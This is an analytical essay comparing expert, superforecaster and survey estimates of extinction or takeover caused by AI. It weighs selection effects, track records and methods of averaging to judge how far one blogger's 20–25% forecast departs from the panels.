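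These 59 people have probably thought about the question more than almost anyone else. But they also found the danger convincing enough to work on it, and someone who decided early on that AI risk was negligible would have chosen another career. As with a poll of priests about the existence of God, the survey can't separate the influence of what respondents have learned from the influence of what led them to the job.

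A public event on AI risk at Harvard University is an extreme case of such selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before anyone had spoken, the audience's median answer to a question adapted from AI Impacts was between 40% and 60%. The organisers had added the assumption that AI development would continue unimpeded, but that is unlikely to explain most of the difference from the researchers' 5%. Many people probably came because they were already worried.

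Selection of this kind is a less obvious explanation for the forecast by Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with a strong tournament record. In 2022, the group estimated a chance of about 25% that misaligned AI would take over by 2100. Misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers didn't intend, and a takeover wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* guesses that Samotsvety's members had spent longer on the question than the XPT's superforecasters and knew more about the technology. The commenter also thinks that the definitions are hard to compare, but that the two groups would still disagree a lot if they answered the same question. If so, a good forecasting record doesn't by itself lead people to a low estimate.

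Newspapers and websites have run smaller polls with similar results. Svenska Dagbladet, a Swedish newspaper, asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at the same university put the probability between 60% and 80%, while some respondents called the risk low and others said nobody knows enough to give a number. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the website Cybernews, in which more than four in ten saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century.

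AI systems agree with each other much more closely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%. However, developers train these models on much of the same text, which probably includes reports of the AI Impacts surveys. By the formula for correlated errors, the models' answers may therefore add hardly any evidence beyond what is in that text.

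### What there is to disagree with

The table lists the main forecasts. A group's median is not a direct forecast of extinction if the group answered a question about something else.

| Question | Group | Date | Respondents | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100 | XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 89 in the group | 0.38% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | XPT AI experts | 2022 | Some of the 80 experts | 3% |
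| AI catastrophe by 2100 | XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 89 in the group | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | XPT AI experts | 2022 | Some of the 80 experts | 12% |
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse from AI by 2100 | Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration | 2023 | 11 | 0.12% |
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse from AI by 2100 | Concerned group in the adversarial collaboration | 2023 | 11 | 20% |
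| AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow | LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | 339 when the panel began | 2% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress to 2030 is rapid | LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | 339 when the panel began | 10% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no end date | AI researchers | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no end date | AI researchers | December 2024 | 1,580 in the whole survey | 10% |
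| Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | 25% |
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | Samotsvety | 2022 | A small team | 25% |

The two sides' estimates differed by a factor of about 8 in the XPT and about 170 in the adversarial collaboration. Differences in wording can't explain these gaps, because both sides in each study answered the same question after weeks or months of discussion. So there is no consensus on the size of the risk, even among people who have studied each other's arguments.

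The groups do agree that the risk isn't zero. Every median in the table is above one in a thousand, even the median for people recruited for their scepticism, though some individuals in these surveys answered 0%. The groups also seem to agree that faster progress makes things worse. LEAP's experts said so directly, and the XPT's superforecasters more than doubled their forecast of extinction when they assumed AI would match human abilities by 2070. A person who says extinction from AI is impossible, or that the speed of progress makes no difference, therefore disagrees with nearly everyone who has forecast it.

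Between those limits, whether someone is a dissenter depends on which group they are compared with. A layperson who gives human extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance agrees with the XPT's AI experts, but their forecast is eight times as high as the superforecasters'. If they don't know which group to trust and weight both equally, the combined forecast is about 1.7% when they average the probabilities and 1.1% when they average the log-odds. A forecast of 0.5% or 4% is within a factor of four of both averages, a smaller gap than the one between the two groups.

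Alexander's 20–25% is a much larger departure. It is close to the medians of the concerned group, the AI safety leaders and Samotsvety, but all three were forecasting something broader than extinction, and at least the first two were already far more worried than most experts. On extinction alone, his estimate is about seven times that of the XPT's AI experts and about sixty times that of its superforecasters.

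## Applying the checks to the AI extinction forecasts

Alexander ran most of these checks in 2023, when he asked whether the XPT should change his 33% forecast. Neither of his usual excuses seemed to apply, but he lowered it only to 20–25%, mainly because he doubted that the participants knew enough about AI. Nobody could score the tournament's forecasts at the time. Researchers have since scored some of them and reported more about who took part and how the debates went, so we can test each step of his reasoning.

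### Incentives and who took part

Some people suspected that the superforecasters gave low numbers out of habit. Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, so someone used to prediction contests might avoid a high forecast. Alexander answered that most of the tournament's money rewarded other things, such as forecasting smaller events, persuading other participants and guessing what they would say. He also thought nobody would bother to lower a forecast from 3% to 0.4%, since survival to 2100 would hardly count against either number.

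He seems to be right that money didn't push the forecasts down, but the tournament rewarded accuracy about extinction less than he assumed. Ezra Karger explained to Rodriguez and Harris that participants weren't rewarded for their own forecasts of extinction, but did earn rewards for predicting what superforecasters and experts would say. The institute's report mainly uses the unrewarded forecasts. In the earlier experiment on reciprocal scoring, people who weren't rewarded for accuracy forecast worse than people who were. Participants may therefore have taken less care over their extinction forecasts than it appears, though this doesn't show whether the medians are too high or too low.

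Selection probably affected the forecasts more than money did. According to the tournament's report, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good and in which many people worry about AI. In the previous year, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk. As with the AI safety leaders, this selection probably makes the experts' median higher than that of a random sample of equally knowledgeable people. However, these percentages cover all 80 experts, and only 32 of them specialised in AI.

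Other selection effects worked in the opposite direction. Karger says the most worried specialists may have refused to spend 50 hours on forecasts when they could be reducing the dangers. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong. If all these people had joined, the two medians might have been even further apart.

About half of the experts who joined dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. Over the tournament, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Some experts may have found the superforecasters' arguments convincing, but the departures or the news at the time could also explain part of the fall. Karger warns against reading much into it.

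The background material may also have influenced the answers. One critic points out that it listed seven earlier forecasts of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. A participant who put the risk of extinction at 22% suspected that others avoided going above the best-known high estimates, around 10%, for fear of looking crazy.

People who work at AI companies weren't a separate group in the tournament, but readers often hear their forecasts. These employees have reasons both to understate and to overstate the risk. Many own shares that could lose value if governments restricted the technology, which gives them a reason to call it safe. But calling a product powerful enough to end civilisation makes it sound valuable, and staff whose job is to make AI safe have a reason to stress the danger. Nobody can correct a forecast for these motives without knowing which is stronger.

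Alexander faces such pressures too. He had already published his 33%, and many of the people he trusts on the subject are worried about AI. Overall, the check on incentives and selection does little to support his forecast. Its clearest result is that the experts' 3% may be too high because of who became an expert, and correcting for that would move a reader further from 33%.

### How well the participants knew AI

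Alexander relied most on an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with, and thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he met. The tournament had 59 questions, and the organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 and look at more if possible. McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on a few central issues, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability.

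Many superforecasters told McCluskey that recent progress in AI looked like the hype that had led to earlier disappointments. One thought it was a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causation, and the superforecaster began to think the problem might be solvable. He probably had similar objections that they never discussed.

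Alexander wrote that he was tempted to defer to "experts" in the abstract, but found this harder when he heard their actual arguments, which he had long considered bad. This is mostly a difference of judgement by the test from the section on reasoning errors, because the superforecasters wouldn't have to admit that suspecting hype was a mistake. People had overestimated AI for decades. One of Alexander's readers replied that he felt the same way about the arguments for AI doom.

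McCluskey also saw only a small part of the tournament. According to its report, the experts included well-published AI researchers from leading industrial laboratories. People on the other side had similar complaints. A more sceptical participant found that most of those worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and hadn't dealt with its advocates' strongest critics. Another remembered people who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is logically inconsistent.

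Karger, who followed the debates as they happened, told Rodriguez and Harris that some were excellent, while others felt like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand. In one, an expert based a forecast on Toby Ord's book, and a superforecaster answered that this was a random philosopher's opinion, not evidence. Karger still thinks the participants engaged more than in any other study of these risks.

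A thin debate is a good reason to trust both medians less. It would favour Alexander only if better-informed sceptics would have moved towards him, and the later adversarial collaboration suggests they wouldn't have. Its organisers tried to fix the weaknesses McCluskey described by limiting the debate to AI, arranging video calls and bringing in outside specialists. They also found the concerned participants by asking staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists who think a lot about AI risk. The sceptics' median still ended at 0.12%.

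The organisers had picked these sceptics for their very low forecasts, so a typical superforecaster might have moved more. But Alexander's main reason for standing firm was that the people who disagreed with him hadn't heard the case properly, and the sceptics who did hear it didn't change their minds.

### The questions that have resolved

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports how participants did on the 38 XPT questions with known outcomes. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened on three tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. The last column divides the experts' probability by the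 superforecasters'.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** | |

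If these four results were independent, we could multiply their ratios, which would favour the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of about 65. They aren't independent, because the same improvements in language models helped with all of them. If they should count as only one result, the factor is about 3. Either way, the results favour the experts' view of AI progress, although the experts also thought these outcomes unlikely.

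Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. The experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

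Over all 38 questions, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile. A layperson who wants to overrule the panel shouldn't ignore this result, because it is the most direct comparison available between people like them and the XPT's forecasters.

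The participants weren't especially impressive either, since individually they failed to beat a rule that predicts no change or one that continues the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suits simple rules. In 2023, Alexander had noticed that the experts and superforecasters gave sensible answers when they had past data. For example, he estimated from history that a natural pandemic had about a 20% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100. The experts said 8% and the superforecasters 4%, and he thought both reasonable because medicine has improved. Extinction from AI has no past trend to continue, so the panel's skill at questions with past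 data is of little use there.

Forecasters have kept underestimating AI since the XPT. In late 2025, LEAP asked forecasters about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly afterwards, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. Earlier models had each solved one, but together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2's five was a smaller advance than the percentages suggest.

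### From capability to extinction

People often take these misses as proof that the extinction forecasts were also too low. Whether they were depends on what the forecasters believed would happen once AI became very capable. If we ignore any risk from weaker systems, then

P(AI extinction) = P(very capable AI) × P(AI extinction, given very capable AI).

Faster progress makes human-level AI likely to arrive sooner, but it doesn't necessarily make that AI more likely to cause extinction. The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction rose only to 1% when they assumed human-level AI by 2070. A reader who thinks they badly underestimated AI progress can therefore raise their forecast to about 1% without claiming any expertise. That is still a third of the experts' median and far below Alexander's forecast. To get to 20%, the reader also has to reject the superforecasters' view of what such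 an AI would do, which the benchmark results don't directly test.

Alexander made much the same point in 2023. He looked at Metaculus, where the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe had risen from 6% to 15% since the summer of 2022. If the superforecasters' estimate had risen proportionally, their 2% would have become 5%. But he doubted that it had, because most of them already expected human-level AI by 2100 and disagreed mainly about whether it would be dangerous. The institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and most of them hadn't changed their minds.

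The XPT's other answers support this. The two groups roughly agreed about what AI would be able to do but disagreed about how much it would change the world. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060, which isn't a huge difference for a forecast about 2100. But Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

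Short-range accuracy also had almost no correlation with participants' views on the long-term risks. If understanding AI progress led people to see the danger, we might expect the more accurate forecasters to be more worried, but they were about as worried as the rest. The 38 questions covered several subjects, so this is a weak test of whether people who were right about AI in particular judged AI risk better.

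Superforecasters may have underestimated AI because they generally assume that the world changes slowly. The same assumption may have lowered their estimate of the risk of extinction after human-level AI, in which case their 1% is also too low. This is plausible, and it justifies moving some weight from the superforecasters to the experts. But we can't infer from it how large the error is, and the climate results show that expecting more change can also be a mistake.

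The next useful results will arrive in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by a factor of 9 on the arrival of AGI, but it will be much weaker evidence about whether AGI kills everyone.

### The case for siding with the superforecasters

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asked whether faster science is good for the world if it also helps people engineer deadly viruses. His results depended on which of the XPT's two groups he believed. He estimated that the experts' forecasts implied a yearly risk of extinction from such viruses about 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did, and he put the chance that the superforecasters were right at about 3 in 4. His subject was biology, but his reasons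 for favoring the superforecasters could also apply to AI.

Clancy first looked at how well participants predicted each other's forecasts. Among superforecasters, the fifth who did this best put the risk of extinction from any cause at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. He thinks people who can predict what others will say probably understand others' arguments best, and these people were less worried. Karger and colleagues found that people who were very concerned about AI overestimated how concerned others were.

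This evidence is weaker than it looks. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone whose forecast is close to the typical one will predict other people's forecasts fairly well without understanding them. The typical forecasts in this tournament were low, so someone who forecast 32% was likely to predict them badly even if 32% was correct.

Clancy's next reason is that the worried participants seemed worried about everything. The third of participants most concerned about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid or a supervolcano, would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The least concerned third gave 0.01%. AI has little to do with such disasters, so he suspects that general pessimism or optimism affected both groups' answers. He thinks too much pessimism is more likely than too much optimism, because pessimists are drawn to studying catastrophes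 and superforecasters find out when they have been too optimistic.

Karger notes that the same pattern could come from a reasonable belief that societies are vulnerable to any disaster. Superforecasters also get less correction than Clancy suggests, because saying 0.1% instead of 1% barely affects their Brier score. They have had some feedback on AI, which showed that they had underestimated it.

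His last reason is the experts' record, which he admits is scant. In one study of aid programmes, academics and superforecasters predicted results two to nine years ahead about equally well, but superforecasters were better at saying how uncertain those results were. In another, experts forecast biological weapons attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. The middle of their ranges implied 2.75 attacks and the bottom implied 1.23, but apparently there was only one. A single small count can't show very well which of these forecasts was better.

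Suppose a reader accepts Clancy's 3 in 4 for AI. If one of the two groups has the right model, the reader should average the probabilities:

0.75 × 0.38% + 0.25 × 3% ≈ 1.0%.

Clancy wrote before the institute had scored the XPT's questions. If the reader counts the AI results as a factor of 3 in the experts' favour, the odds become even and the average rises to 1.7%. This probably gives the results too much influence, since they concern AI progress rather than danger. No choice of weights can take the average above 3%, so a reader who wants a higher number needs a reason to think both groups' forecasts are too low.

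### Whether these probabilities are good enough to use

Some people would rather not start from either number. In *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a writer who normally adopts the forecasting platforms' numbers complains that no pooled forecast of existential risk looks reliable, partly because data on long-range forecasting is lacking. Karger himself doesn't think we can assume that the truth lies between the XPT's two medians. If people can't tell one in a million from one in a thousand, both medians may be much too high.

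He gave Rodriguez and Harris an example of how loosely people use such numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said on a podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI, before putting the chance that it would cause human extinction at around 15%, which is an enormous risk for someone choosing between policies.

Even if these forecasts are unreliable, the risk isn't necessarily small, and a policy-maker still has to estimate it. A government that spends nothing on a danger is acting as though it were too small to matter. Clancy thinks the XPT's forecasts are the best anyone could feasibly produce, and that critics should have to explain why we shouldn't start from them. Karger recommends testing a decision with both groups' numbers. If the answer stays the same, it doesn't matter who is right, and if it changes, the decision-maker should be less confident.

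Suppose a $10 billion programme would reduce the risk of extinction from AI by a hundredth of its size. We count only the 8 billion people alive today.

| Risk of AI extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (XPT AI experts) | 2.4 million | About $4,200 |
| 0.38% (XPT superforecasters) | 304,000 | About $33,000 |
| 1 in 30 million (public survey with examples) | About 3 | About $3.8 billion |

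A government that would pay $100,000 to save a life should fund the programme whichever XPT forecast it accepts. One that would pay only $10,000 has to decide which of the two groups is closer to the truth. If the true risk is closer to the figure in the last row, the programme is a waste of money. The assumption that the programme reduces the risk by a hundredth is also a guess, and could be as wrong as any of the forecasts.

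In Clancy's own case, the experts' forecasts imply that the danger from engineered viruses outweighs the benefits of faster science if humanity's future is worth more than roughly 100 to 500 years of today's global welfare. The superforecasters' forecasts raise that threshold to 20,000 to 100,000 years. Clancy didn't multiply everything together to get a final answer because he distrusts models that go far beyond historical experience. He recommended working separately on speeding up science and reducing risk.

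The XPT's groups agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The probabilities seem good enough for ranking dangers and for making decisions that would be the same across a wide range of estimates. They can't justify a policy that makes sense at 3% but not at 1%.

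### The weight Alexander gave himself

We can now work out how much Alexander trusted his own estimate. On the log-odds scale, his 33% is −0.71, the AI experts' 3% is −3.48 and the superforecasters' 0.38% is −5.57. His final 20–25% is between −1.39 and −1.10. Against the experts, the lower end implies a weight on his own estimate of

(−1.39 + 3.48) / (−0.71 + 3.48) ≈ 0.76.

The table gives the range for each group, and repeats the calculation with plain probabilities.

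| Compared with | Weight on his own 33%, using log-odds | Weight on his own 33%, using probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts' 3% | 76–86% | 57–73% |
| Superforecasters' 0.38% | 86–92% | 60–75% |

Using probabilities makes him look more modest, but that scale applies if he thinks either his whole model or the panel's is right. He would then have to believe that his is more likely to be right. On the log-odds scale, assuming a correlation of 0.25 between his errors and each group's, the weighting formula gives his weights only if the experts' typical error is 1.5 to 1.9 times his and the superforecasters' is 1.9 to 2.3 times his.

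It's hard to find support for that in the evidence. The participants' poor knowledge of AI and the lack of feedback about extinction increase the panel's error, but Alexander has no feedback about extinction either. He probably knows the arguments for AI risk better than the average superforecaster does. However, the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration learned many of the same arguments and barely changed their forecasts.

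Alexander also argued, half jokingly, that the superforecasters and experts had set him an example by refusing to change their own minds. But their stubbornness doesn't show that refusing to change their minds made them accurate. Karger and colleagues suspect that many of them looked for evidence confirming their views, since nobody could embarrass them over a forecast for 2100. The AI experts did move a little, from 6% to 3%. They would have moved that far if they had given their own estimate about 71% of the weight and the superforecasters' initial 0.5% the rest, though some of the fall may have come from people dropping out.

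A more generous approach would give Alexander's estimate the same weight as each group's. Averaging 0.38%, 3% and 33% then gives 3.7% using log-odds and 12% using probabilities, both still well below 20%. A single blogger wouldn't normally deserve as much weight as 89 superforecasters, but his 33% can represent a larger group of worried people, including the AI safety leaders, whose median of 25% also covered permanent disempowerment.

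Someone in Alexander's position could therefore defend a final credence of several percent, and perhaps 12% if they think there is a one-in-three chance that the worried camp's whole picture is right. To stay at 20–25%, he would need a reason to trust his judgement over the panel's, such as a long record of scored forecasts on AI questions or an argument that changes informed sceptics' minds. He couldn't make himself believe a lower number, but that isn't evidence that 20–25% is accurate.

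### Saying that the risk is practically zero

People who call the risk practically zero often cite the superforecasters against Alexander, but if they mean one in a million, they disagree with the superforecasters more than he does. The odds implied by the superforecasters' 0.38% are about 3,800 times as high as one in a million, while the odds implied by Alexander's 33% are about 130 times as high as the superforecasters'. On the log-odds scale, the one-in-a-million forecast is 8.2 units from the superforecasters' forecast, and Alexander's is 4.9 units from it.

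The same checks apply to someone who thinks the forecasts are too high. They may say that the experts exaggerate the danger because their careers depend on it. That could justify giving the experts less weight, but it can't explain the superforecasters' 0.38% forecast, since most of them don't work on existential risk. They could also complain that the participants knew too little about machine learning, but that alone doesn't suggest that the risk is lower.

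They usually argue that killing everyone would be extremely difficult. Millions of people live in remote places, an AI would need factories and supply chains that people could sabotage, and it might have no reason to hunt down the last survivors. These are good points, and XPT forecasters made some of them during the tournament. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% already reflects them, so a reader who repeats them adds no evidence that the panel lacked.

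The record also gives more reason for caution here than it does for Alexander. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, and it won one. That is a reason to be wary of very small probabilities for unprecedented things AI might do, though one surprise doesn't show that extinction is likely. In the adversarial collaboration, even the sceptics thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. If they are right, a one in a million chance of extinction means that such an AI has only about a 1 in 900,000 chance of causing it, and nobody has a record of telling 1 in 900,000 from 1 in 900 on a question like this.

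Suppose this person considers the panel and moves from one in a million to one in 100,000. Although the new estimate is ten times as high, it still leaves 72% of the weight on their original estimate against the superforecasters and 78% against the experts, not much less than Alexander kept. If they gave their original estimate the same weight as each group's, as we did for him, the average would be 0.05% with log-odds and 1.1% with probabilities. The log-odds average is much lower because it is more sensitive to a single tiny forecast, and a forecast of zero would make it zero whatever everyone else believed.

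A layperson who doubts that AI could kill everyone can reasonably give a probability below the superforecasters' median, perhaps 0.1% or 0.2%, because the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave 0.12% after 80 hours of work. A layperson would need the same kind of special evidence to justify a forecast of one in a million as to justify one of 20–25%.
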